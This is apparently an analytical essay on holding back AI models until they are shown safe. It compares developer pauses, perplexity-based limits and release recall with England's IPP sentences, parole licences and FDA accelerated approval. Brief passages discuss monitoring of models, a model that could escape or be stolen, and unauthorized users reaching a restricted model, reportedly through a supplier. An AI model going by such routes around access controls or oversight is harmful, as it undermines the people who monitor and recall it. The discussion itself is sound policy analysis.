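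In an earlier and longer hold, Anthropic kept its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. These cases show that a developer sometimes waits to its own disadvantage, but not how large a disadvantage it would accept. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the November announcement, but we can infer little from the rise because a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

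In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that caution brings rewards that a table like the first one omits. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company known for responsible practices attracts staff and its competitors copy those practices to keep up. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. In the first game, the reward for waiting would have to exceed 1 to make waiting the best reply to a rival that waits, and exceed 3 to make it the best reply to a rival that releases.

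Amodei admits that this strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic draws others into a race for capability as well as safety, which isn't worth it if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. The recruiting story supports Amodei's claim that companies copy each other's practices, but it comes from Amodei himself, and hiring a researcher matters much less to a company than being months ahead with a model.

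### Common limits and the trouble with measuring them

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, describe the same uncertainty about rivals in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They give the September pause as an example and say it had "a real competitive cost". If the race resembles the second game, a shared standard that everyone could check would largely solve this problem.

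OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a measure for such a standard eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If *P*₁ to *P*_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *P*₁ + ln *P*₂ + … + ln *P*_N) / *N*

On OpenAI's main dataset, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right continuation a probability of 37 percent, and the later model gave it 47 percent.

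Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be, and developers may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could produce a sudden run of pretraining advances as early as 2027, too fast for monitoring research to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

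This has two advantages over a threshold for a particular dangerous capability. Developers can track the score during training, before there is a finished model that could escape or be stolen, and nobody has to guess which danger will appear. The milestone also gives developers a specific problem to work on while they wait. But Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

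A limit can reassure rivals only if they can measure each other against it, and perplexity has serious weaknesses as such a measure. Pachocki concedes that companies use different training data and evaluation sets, but he believes developers can find ways to compare scores if they commit to transparency. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal codebase, which its rivals can't run their models on. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's head of AI objects that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. The first objection matters more for a limit, because a developer that suspects its rivals of choosing a dataset that favours them has no reason to stop.

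Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they are nearly three years apart, while GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored better than either. A limit set between those scores would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the far more capable GPT-5.2. Pachocki suggests combining perplexity with other measurements, and a workable limit would depend heavily on which ones.

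Altman and Brockman build on the proposal with two principles. The first is that developers should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could be relaxed as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should pass each successive capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Tech Trenches points out that the post gives no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. In the first game, an unenforced principle changes nothing, because each developer still earns more by releasing.

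Amodei wants Congress to provide the enforcement. His proposals include mandatory testing and power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In the game, a penalty on untested release has the same effect as a reward for waiting. A penalty above 1 makes mutual restraint stable, and one above 3 makes waiting the best choice whatever the rival does. A law could set the penalty that high, which no company can do alone.

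He also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their more capable successors. After training a significantly more powerful model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it in research on the next one. This would give people time to study the model. Like a wait before release, the delay has option value, because flaws that a model introduces into its successor may be hard to find later.

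Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with safety research exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities work, and that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking compliance. Amodei would probably concede part of this, since he writes in the same essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

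Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei's proposed legislation for frontier laboratories would favour established companies that can afford many lawyers. He also says Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop a model, according to Freedom Bunker. The first objection has some force, because a fixed wait and the cost of testing would burden a small laboratory trying to reach the frontier more than an established one. However, the rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so smaller companies would be exempt until they got close.

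American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says the American lead over them is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and any wait has to fit within that lead. If a company trained three frontier models a year, waits of 60 to 90 days would total 6 to 9 months. The company would lose less time than that, since its researchers could keep working with the previous model. International agreement looked distant when Amodei first called for a slower pace in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leadership dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook".

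It is also unclear how much delay would be enough. In September, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. He still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

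Only the first of these reasons depends on rivals. So thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If so, the race is the obstacle, and better verification or a treaty could remove it. If not, his case for continuing rests on the benefits and on his confidence in safe development. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible, but he does not say what evidence would end that belief.

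## Sentences without a fixed end: imprisonment for public protection

An indeterminate decision withholds release, with no end date, until somebody shows that release would be safe. From 1917 to 1977, California gave indeterminate sentences to most people it sent to state prison. A judge might sentence a robber to one year to life, and a state board later decided how long he served. In theory, prison would reform him and the board would recognise when it had. By the 1970s the system had few defenders. Prisoners complained that the board could keep them for almost any reason, conservatives thought it let people out too early, and researchers who reviewed rehabilitation programmes found little sign that they reduced reoffending. A 1976 law declared that the purpose of imprisonment was punishment, and from July 1977 most offenders in California got fixed terms.

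England and Wales adopted a similar idea in 2005 with imprisonment for public protection (IPP). According to The Justice Gap, Lord Woolf, then the most senior judge, had tried to talk the Home Secretary, David Blunkett, out of it. Blunkett has since called the sentence his biggest regret. Parliament abolished it in 2012, but people are still serving it. For every year since the sentence began, the Ministry of Justice has published a count of those who have never left custody. These counts are the longest record, for any indeterminate decision, of what happens when an authority waits for proof of safety.

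### From conviction to recall

*Unjust Deserts* (Jacobson and Hough, 2010) uses interviews with judges, Parole Board members and prison psychologists to describe how the sentence worked. The sentence applied to people convicted of any of 96 violent or sexual offences that carried a maximum of at least ten years, but whose crime was not serious enough for a life sentence.

The judge then decided whether the offender was dangerous, meaning that he posed a significant risk of serious harm to the public through further offences on the official list. If he already had a conviction for a listed offence, the judge had to presume that he was dangerous unless that would be unreasonable. If the judge found him dangerous, the sentence was mandatory.

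Next the judge set the tariff, normally half the fixed sentence the crime would otherwise have earned, because prisoners on fixed sentences usually left at the halfway point. A man whose robbery deserved four years got a tariff of two. After those two years under IPP he could only ask for release, whereas under a fixed sentence he would have gone home.

During the tariff he was meant to take courses to reduce his risk. Most were group programmes about the attitudes and habits of thought behind offending, and parole panels regarded completing them as essential. The Parole Board could release him only if it was satisfied that confining him was no longer necessary to protect the public. Once released, he spent at least ten years on licence, possibly the rest of his life, and could be recalled to prison for breaking its conditions. After a recall he had to satisfy the Board again.

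Prisoners thus bore the burden of proof at release, and many repeat offenders had already borne it at sentencing, so an inconclusive file could count against them both times.

### How many people it caught

The forecast usually quoted for the new sentence was about 900 prisoners. The actual number exceeded that within 15 months. By the end of 2009, courts had imposed 6,034 of these sentences, and Jacobson and Hough concluded that the official projections had been totally inadequate. To their knowledge, nobody planning the sentence had looked up how often people with similar records had reoffended, which would have given at least a rough base rate.

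Many of the crimes were not especially serious. At first, a third of IPP prisoners had tariffs of two years or less. In response, Parliament removed the presumption of dangerousness in 2008, let judges choose whether to impose the sentence and, with some exceptions, ruled it out for tariffs under two years. Courts passed roughly 120 IPP sentences a month before the change took effect and about 75 a month afterwards. But the change did not apply to people already sentenced, so a man given a one-year tariff in 2006 was still under IPP after someone convicted of the same offence in 2009 had finished a fixed term.

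Parliament did the same in 2012, when it abolished IPP for new cases only. In *Towards Reform*, Grimshaw (2025) calls this a compromise. Courts gained a new extended sentence for dangerous offenders, with a long licence but a fixed end, while thousands of people remained on IPP sentences. The table uses the yearly figures in the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026).

| 30 June | IPP prisoners never released |
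|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,079 |
| 2009 | 5,240 |
| 2012 | 6,078 |
| 2015 | 4,614 |
| 2018 | 2,745 |
| 2021 | 1,722 |
| 2024 | 1,132 |
| 2026 | 856 |

By 30 September 2026 the number had fallen to 832. Courts imposed roughly 8,700 IPP sentences in total, so nearly one in ten of the people who received one has never been released. Of those still in prison after their tariff expired, about eight in ten have served at least ten years beyond it, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026).

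According to the same statistics, another 1,415 IPP prisoners had been released but were back in custody on recall at the end of June 2026. They outnumber those who have never been released, so most IPP prisoners now in custody have persuaded the Parole Board at least once that they were safe.

The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 made it easier for released prisoners to have their licences ended. Previously, a released prisoner had to wait ten years before the Board could consider ending his licence. The Act cut this to three years. If the Board does not end the licence then, it now ends automatically after two more years in the community without a recall. The Prison Reform Trust's *Modest but welcome progress in the long journey for IPP reform* reports that 1,742 people reached the end of their sentence in this way in November 2024. The number on licence fell from 2,885 in September to 1,376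 in December. The Act did much less for people still in prison, who had to meet the same release test.

### Why waiting produced so little evidence

Delaying release is useful only if it reduces the danger or produces evidence that could change the decision. Courses were supposed to do both for IPP prisoners, but often the prisoners could not take them. Prisons had too few places and turned many IPP prisoners away, some because of mental illness or limited intellectual ability. At the end of 2009, about 2,500 IPP prisoners were past their tariff, and the Parole Board had released only 94 since the sentence was introduced. Delays in parole hearings made this worse, but even a prompt hearing is of little use to a prisoner who has no evidence of reduced risk.

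Prisoners who did get a place on a course may not have become any safer. In 2017 the Ministry of Justice published an evaluation of its main prison course for sexual offenders, the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme. The evaluation compared 2,562 men who had taken the course between 2000 and 2012 with 13,219 sexual offenders who had not, matching the two groups on 87 recorded facts such as age and criminal history. Over an average of about eight years, 10 percent of the treated men and 8 percent of the others committed another sexual offence.

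That is 20 extra offenders per 1,000 men treated. This was not a randomised trial, so the result does not prove that the course did harm. Prison staff may have chosen men who worried them for reasons not recorded in the database, and those men would have been more likely to reoffend with or without treatment. But if the course had greatly reduced risk, only a large hidden difference between the groups could have concealed it. The Ministry withdrew the programme that year. The finding covers one course for one kind of offender, and other programmes may do better, though Grimshaw notes that even their supporters now claim only some effect. For years, parole panels had been asking sexual offenders for a certificate that, on this evidence, did not indicate a lower risk.

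Panels can also look at how a man behaves in prison, but prison differs so much from life outside that good behaviour there is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a panel thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a prisoner would be violent outside. In any one year in prison, 90 percent of men who would be harmless outside avoid violence, and so do 80 percent of men who would be dangerous. Each year without violence then multiplies the odds of danger by 8/9. After five such years the probability is still 19 percent. If the panel wants it below 5 percent, it has to wait for 18 such years.

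Few people could produce such a record. Dangerous men have a year with a violent incident twice as often as harmless men, so one such year doubles the odds that a man is dangerous and cancels the evidence of almost six clean years. Even a man who would be harmless outside has a 10 percent chance of a violent incident in each year of prison. Over 18 years he has an 85 percent chance of at least one, and the chance rises the longer the board waits.

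Suppose the board lets him out for short, supervised periods, and that 95 percent of harmless men but only 50 percent of dangerous ones get through a period without a serious breach. One successful period lowers the probability that he is dangerous from 30 percent to 18, about as much as five years of calm in a cell, and four lower it to below 5 percent. These rates are invented, like the others, and letting a dangerous man out exposes the public to a risk that keeping him in does not. But a trial in conditions closer to freedom generally separates dangerous men from harmless ones better, which is why the probability falls faster.

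Prisons already run such trials, called release on temporary licence. Between January and March 2026, prisons granted 105,424 temporary releases across all types of prisoner, and 224 of them failed. Prisons choose people they expect to come back, so IPP prisoners as a group would probably do worse, but the low failure rate suggests prisons could try releasing more of them this way. In 2025, twenty years after the first IPP sentences, the government promised IPP prisoners more access to temporary release, according to the UK Parliament's *HMPPS Annual Report on the IPP Sentence 2024/25* (2025).

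Detention can also create the problems that keep a person detained. Grimshaw points out that changeable risks, such as poor mental health, do not necessarily improve in prison. The Independent's *The nightmarish catch-22 at the heart of a burning injustice* gives the example of Thomas White, who received an IPP sentence for stealing a mobile phone. In 13 years he set fire to himself and smashed his face on the floor, and the authorities then moved him to a hospital. He has learned that he will go back to prison when he is stable, still without a release date.

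He was one of many. At the end of 2024, secure hospitals held 233 people on IPP sentences, compared with 264 a decade earlier, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *HMPPS report reveals recalled IPP prisoners spend significantly longer in prison*. The number of never-released prisoners fell by nearly four-fifths over roughly the same decade, so hospital patients are now a much larger share of those who remain. People who were already ill may have been the hardest to release, or the sentence may have made people ill. Probably both happened, but the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

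The Independent also links the sentence to almost 100 suicides in prison. This figure is unofficial, and because prisoners with release dates also kill themselves, it does not show how many of those people would have lived under a fixed sentence. To estimate the effect of IPP, researchers would have to compare the suicide rate among IPP prisoners with the rate among similar prisoners who had release dates.

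Professionals who had worked with people on IPP sentences reported that distress also makes a prisoner harder to assess. A man might stop talking to psychologists after ten years of being refused release. If the panel treats his silence as a sign of risk and keeps him in prison, he has another reason to stay silent. An AI developer that withholds a model does not have this particular problem, because unused weights do not deteriorate.

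### Blame for one kind of mistake

Jacobson and Hough found the Parole Board's decisions risk-averse, which they considered understandable, and recommended training to offset this. Training cannot do much while the public blames the Board for releasing someone who reoffends but not for detaining someone who would not have.

Criticism of a release decision can start before the prisoner leaves prison, as a case from November 2026 shows. William Dunlop was serving a life sentence, not IPP, for the murder of Julie Hogg in 1989. A panel found that he had been rehabilitated and approved his release after his fourth application. LBC's *Justice Secretary urges parole board to 'reconsider' release of violent killer* reports that the Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, asked officials to look for grounds to challenge the decision, and that Hogg's son called the Board "not fit for purpose". The family's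 anger is understandable, but nobody was objecting to anything Dunlop had done after release, and another refusal would not have made the news.

Earlier panels had several times recommended moving Dunlop to an open prison, and three justice secretaries had intervened. Open prisons have few physical barriers, and many of their inmates go out to work. Time there would have shown how he behaved in conditions closer to freedom, which is the sort of evidence a later panel most needs. A minister who blocks such a move avoids being blamed for an escape, but leaves the next panel with less evidence for its decision.

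Any blame for a false positive comes late and seldom falls on the people who made the decision. Leroy Douglas robbed a man of a mobile phone in 2005, when he was 23. Mayhew's *Who should be released first from Britain's overcrowded prisons?* reports that the Parole Board approved his release in September 2026, when he was 44, after the United Nations had declared his detention unlawful and arbitrary. The UN's finding was against the British state, and no panel that had refused to release Douglas had to answer for it individually.

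Good figures on serious reoffending would help the Board defend itself, but the public argument is mostly about recalls. There were 426 IPP recalls in 2025, according to a minister's letter quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary papers. Around 1,400 people were on licence at the start of that year, so there were about 30 recalls for every 100 of them. This total doesn't show whether the Board's releases were mistakes, because a man can be recalled for missing appointments as well as for hurting someone. Judging the releases would require knowing how many released IPP prisoners went on to commit a grave offence.

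### Resentencing, a release date or the present test

In 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee called the sentence "irredeemably flawed" and proposed that courts resentence everyone still serving it, replacing each IPP with the sentence the crime deserved. Norris told MPs in September 2026 that of the prisoners never released, 99 percent were past their tariff and 80 percent had served at least ten years beyond it. Most of them would therefore already have served any fixed term a court was likely to give, and prisons would have to release them almost at once.

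The Conservatives object that ending IPP would put dangerous people on the streets. London Business News' *Fears as hundreds of sex offenders to be 'let loose'* reports their claim that it could free up to 700 sexual offenders, of whom 379 have never been released and 321 have returned to prison after a new offence or a breach of conditions. The Conservatives add that these people are in prison because the Parole Board says it is not safe to release them.

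Some of the 700 are surely dangerous, but the last part of the claim overstates what a refusal means. The Board has to refuse whenever it is not satisfied that release is safe. It must therefore refuse a man it believes will attack someone, and also a man about whom it has learned nothing in ten years. The number of refusals doesn't show how many prisoners are of each kind.

Supervision is a more awkward problem, which Jacobson and Hough raised in 2010. A prisoner whose new sentence has expired leaves with no licence, no restrictions and possibly no home. Courts can add a licence by passing an extended sentence, as the Court of Appeal did for Stuart O'Neill, with eight years in custody and eight on licence. But for someone convicted 20 years ago, even that 16-year sentence would have expired. Appeals are also far too slow to deal with the whole group. The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to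 Court of Appeal this year* counts referrals in 2026 up to September. At 25 a year, referring everyone now in custody would take about 90 years.

In 2025 a panel convened by the Howard League for Penal Reform, a charity, proposed instead that each prisoner be given, at his next parole review, a release date no more than two years away. The Board would then decide what has to be in place by that date, such as housing, treatment and supervision, rather than whether he can ever leave. Lord Thomas, a former head of the judiciary, has urged ministers to adopt the proposal. It keeps the licence, which resentencing might not, and the two years could be used for the temporary releases that produce real evidence.

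The weakness of a fixed release date is that some prisoners will still look dangerous when it arrives. The date is useful only if it holds, so some people will go free whom the Parole Board would have kept. The prisons minister, Lord Timpson, said in December 2025 that the government could not take "any steps that would put victims or the public at risk". Applied literally, this would forbid releasing anyone from prison. In the first three months of 2026, English and Welsh prisons released 12,892 people from fixed sentences, most of them on dates that did not depend on proof of safety, and some of them will certainly offend again. The state accepts this risk from people whose crimes were often as bad as those of IPP prisoners or worse, but has declined to accept it from IPP prisoners because it labelled them dangerous between 2005 and 2012.

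If between 5 and 30 percent of the 832 never-released prisoners would commit a grave offence once freed, releasing them all would lead to between 42 and 250 people committing such offences, while holding them all would keep between 582 and 790 harmless people in prison. Under the earlier payoffs that counted a harmless prisoner's detention as −40, release is the better choice when the share is below 33 percent, which covers this whole range. Those payoffs were invented, however, and a minister would have to defend the decision to as many as 250 sets of victims. Close supervision could reduce that number, which is the strongest argument for releasing prisoners under licence on a set date rather than unconditionally.

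Until August 2026 the government rejected both proposals and relied on an action plan to help prisoners pass the existing test. Inside Time's *New Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP) Annual Report and Action Plan* lists the plan's targets for 2026/27, which include a progress review meeting for each prisoner facing the greatest barriers and a decision within six weeks on whether a recalled prisoner can be released again without waiting for a full hearing. These measures are sensible, but the Ministry projected, in figures The Independent obtained, that at least 520 people would still never have been released by March 2030.

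The recent trend alone gives almost exactly that figure. The number of never-released prisoners fell by 12.5 percent in the year to June 2026. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach about 520 in March 2030 and would not drop below 100 until 2042. So the Ministry does not seem to have expected its plan to speed up the decline. The number fell faster in the past, by 18 percent in the year to June 2018, probably because the Board released the easier cases first.

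On 30 August 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end the sentence during the current Parliament. His office contrasted IPP prisoners who had served their punishment many times over with serious criminals whose time in prison was about to be cut. Shead (2026) reports in *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences* that the announcement came with other measures against overcrowding. Freeing space can hardly be the main reason for ending IPP, since its 2,271 prisoners were under 3 percent of the prison population in June. The Howard League welcomed the decision and asked ministers to start preparing people for release.

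Norris told MPs that legislation would come soon. It is still unclear which route the law will take, and the government has added little except that it will work across parties. Most of the 832 could probably leave prison under either proposal without much dispute once they have housing and supervision. Parliament will argue about those whom the Board would still refuse to release. If they go back to the Board under the present test, their sentences will still have no end date. Otherwise, ministers will have to say openly that they are releasing some people whom nobody has shown to be safe.

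## Release under conditions, and recall

Conditional release lets an authority keep some control over a person or AI system that nobody has shown to be safe. The earlier payoff tables were based on a restriction that kept most of the benefit and prevented most of the harm. A real restriction does this only if five parts work: limits on use, monitoring, a trigger for acting, a way to recall the person or system, and a date or finding that ends the conditions.

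The table shows these parts for a prisoner, a drug and an AI model that stays on its developer's computers. The drug has accelerated approval, an American scheme that lets a company sell a drug before a trial has confirmed that it helps patients.

| | Prisoner on licence | Drug with accelerated approval | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Where he lives, whom he may approach | Which illness it may treat | Which users and which requests |
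| Monitoring | Probation officer, sometimes a tag | Confirmatory trial | Filters and stored conversations |
| Trigger | Breach, or signs of rising risk | Failed or neglected trial | Serious misuse or a way round the safeguards |
| Recall | Return to prison | Withdrawal of approval | Access switched off |
| End | Set date or Parole Board decision | Trial confirms the benefit | Developer's judgement |

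Monitoring without recall only records the damage. Recall without an agreed trigger leaves people arguing about whether to act while the harm continues.

### How much harm comes before recall

Let *r* be the rate of harm per user and day, *N* the number of users and *T* the days until somebody has noticed the harm and stopped it. Then

expected harm before recall = *r* × *N* × *T*

Suppose that a model causes one harmful incident per 10 million users each day, and that noticing and stopping the harm takes 10 days.

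| Users | Expected incidents per day | Expected incidents before recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 10 | 100 |

To keep the expected harm from 100 million users as low as it was with 1,000, the developer would have to notice and stop the harm within nine seconds.

At this rate, 1,000 users would cause one incident in 27 years, so a small release is safe but reveals little about the risk. A month without incidents among 1,000 users is 30,000 user-days. By the 3/*n* rule, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below one in 10,000 per user per day. If the developer then opened the model to 100 million people, there could still be up to 10,000 incidents a day.

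Growing in steps is better. If *N*₁ users have gone *T*₁ days without an incident, and the next stage has *N*₂ users and a recall time of *T*₂ days, the expected harm before recall in the next stage is at most

3 × *N*₂ × *T*₂ / (*N*₁ × *T*₁)

with the same confidence. With ten times as many users at each stage, a clean month before each increase and recall within a day, the limit is one incident. Five such steps take a model from 1,000 users to 100 million in five months. This is a reasonable way to release something whose failures are tolerable. For grave harm, one expected incident is far too many, and lowering the limit to 0.01 would require each clean stage to last 3,000 days.

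A developer can recall a model earlier by acting on minor incidents. If 100 minor attacks occur for every grave one, and the developer recalls the model immediately after the first attack of any kind, the expected number of grave attacks is about 0.01. This works only if the developer knows which minor incidents are warnings and the early users resemble the later ones. A trial limited to trusted users leaves out the people most likely to cause harm.

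### Licences and recall to prison

A prisoner on licence in England and Wales must keep in touch with a probation officer, live at an approved address and commit no offence. The licence may add a curfew, an electronic tag or a ban on going near a victim's home. If he breaks a condition, or his behaviour suggests that supervision no longer contains the risk, the officer can ask the Ministry of Justice to revoke the licence, even without a new conviction. If the ministry agrees, the police return him to prison.

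This makes recall fast, but its value depends on how well breaches predict danger. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people on licence would commit a grave offence, that 80 percent of them would first break some condition, and that 40 percent of the other 950 would also break one. Recalling everyone who breaks a condition returns 420 people to prison, of whom 40 (under 10 percent) are dangerous. A narrower trigger, such as approaching a former victim, might catch 25 of the dangerous people and 38 of the others. About 40 percent of those recalled would then be dangerous, but the authorities would miss 25 dangerous people instead of 10.

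American studies give limited support to the idea that supervision itself lowers reoffending. *Does Parole Work?* (Solomon, Kachnowski and Bhati, Urban Institute, 2005) compared prisoners released in 1994. Within two years, police had rearrested 62 percent of those released without supervision, 61 percent of those released automatically under supervision, and 54 percent of those whom a parole board had chosen to release under supervision. Adjusting for differences such as criminal history cut the last group's advantage to about 4 percentage points, which may reflect reassuring things that the boards noticed but the records left out.

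Petersilia and Turner ran a stronger test for the RAND Corporation, published in 1993. In 14 American programmes, they randomly assigned about 2,000 offenders to intensive supervision or to the usual alternative, generally ordinary probation or parole. After a year, police had arrested 37 percent of the closely supervised group and 33 percent of the other group, while 65 percent of the closely supervised group had breached their conditions, compared with 38 percent of the other. Harding and colleagues (2017) found that people in Michigan who had been to prison were more likely to be imprisoned later than similar people given probation, mainly because they broke the terms of their supervision.

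Closer supervision seems mainly to uncover more breaches. It may still prevent some crime. Officers detect more offences by people they watch closely, so equal arrest rates could hide a real fall in offending. Petersilia and Turner found less reoffending among people who took part in treatment, although those people may have been more willing to change. Such studies also provide little evidence about serious offences, because detecting a drop from 5 to 4 percent would take nearly 7,000 people in each group.

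Slobogin (2011), in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, defends sentences based on risk, but only if the state uses the least invasive means that will work and reviews the risk periodically. He would also forbid new restrictions on a detained person unless that person commits another crime or does something that poses an imminent risk of one. Applied to recall, this would rule out prison for a missed appointment alone. Probation officers can reply that they cannot judge the risk from a man they no longer see, which justifies finding and questioning him but is a weak reason to keep him in prison for months. A low threshold for recall could harm IPP prisoners most, because they must satisfy the Parole Board again after a recall.

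### Selling a drug while the trial runs

The United States created accelerated approval in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while they waited for full trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate, a measure such as tumour growth that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a full one if the trial shows a real benefit, and can withdraw it if the trial does not.

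*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had gained 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. But some patients take drugs that do not work. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA also warns that the first trials are generally smaller or shorter than usual.

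Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that half of the accelerated approvals the FDA granted from 1992 to 2021 have become full approvals. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* gives a fuller breakdown for cancer, where the FDA granted accelerated approval to 113 drugs for 167 uses between 1992 and 2022.

| Status in August 2024 | Uses | Share | Median time from approval |
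|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 102 | 61% | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 31 | 19% | 3.8 years |
| Undecided | 34 | 20% | – |

Withdrawals took longer than confirmations, although speed matters more when a drug does not work. A quarter of withdrawals took over seven and a half years. The table probably understates the delay, because 34 uses are still undecided and the slowest of them cannot be included yet.

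Late trials are part of the reason. In 2022, federal investigators found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their original completion dates. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026, seven of them more than a year late. The problem may have shrunk, but the two counts use different definitions. Citeline's *The Long And Short Of Accelerated Approval Accountability In US* reports an extreme case, the withdrawal of an antimicrobial whose confirmatory studies were more than a decade overdue.

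Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows that recall can be slow even when the follow-up trial is finished. The FDA approved it in February 2011 for women who had already had one premature baby. In the first trial, about 37 percent of the women who received it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on placebo. The trial used the timing of birth as a surrogate for the baby's health.

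The results of the confirmatory trial, which included about 1,700 women, were published in 2019. Eleven percent of the treated women and 11.5 percent of the others gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the treated group were no healthier. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the agency didn't hold a hearing until October 2022. It withdrew the approval in April 2023, 12 years after Makena went on sale and about four years after the trial failed.

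Early release had also made the evidence harder to collect and easier to dispute. Once American doctors could prescribe Makena, few of their patients had reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo, so most participants came from other countries. Defenders of the drug could then argue that the trial's results did not apply to American women at higher risk.

In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way when it grants accelerated approval, and withdraw approval through a faster procedure. Companies must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. FDA cancer data suggest that requiring an earlier trial could help. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that drugs converted to full approval in an average of three years if the trial was already running and 4.9 years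 if it started later. Some of that gap may only reflect the earlier start, or companies with better drugs preparing their trials sooner.

For Makena, the faster withdrawal procedure would have mattered more, because its confirmatory trial had begun before the approval. Doctors can also react before a regulator does. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research in which use of cancer drugs fell after a negative confirmatory trial. But this informal recall depends on somebody finishing the trial, and a company that expects a bad result has little reason to hurry while its drug remains on sale. If the approval expired on a set date unless the trial had reported, the company would have a reason to finish, but patients could lose a useful drug because of a delay they did not cause.

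### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages in 2019. In February it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own replica. OpenAI could monitor for misuse and stop after any stage, but it could not recall a version it had already published.

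Anthropic kept more control over Claude Mythos Preview because it never published the weights. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 7 April that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. The company gave access to its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It did not plan to make this model generally available, but it hoped to offer similar abilities widely once it had adequate safeguards.

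The limit on users failed immediately. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they did not use it for cybersecurity, and Anthropic was investigating a claim that they had got access through an outside supplier. The lack of reported damage was therefore due more to these users' intentions than to the restriction.

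On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. A week later, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic may have completed important tests in that week, but the two announcements do not explain why its judgement changed.

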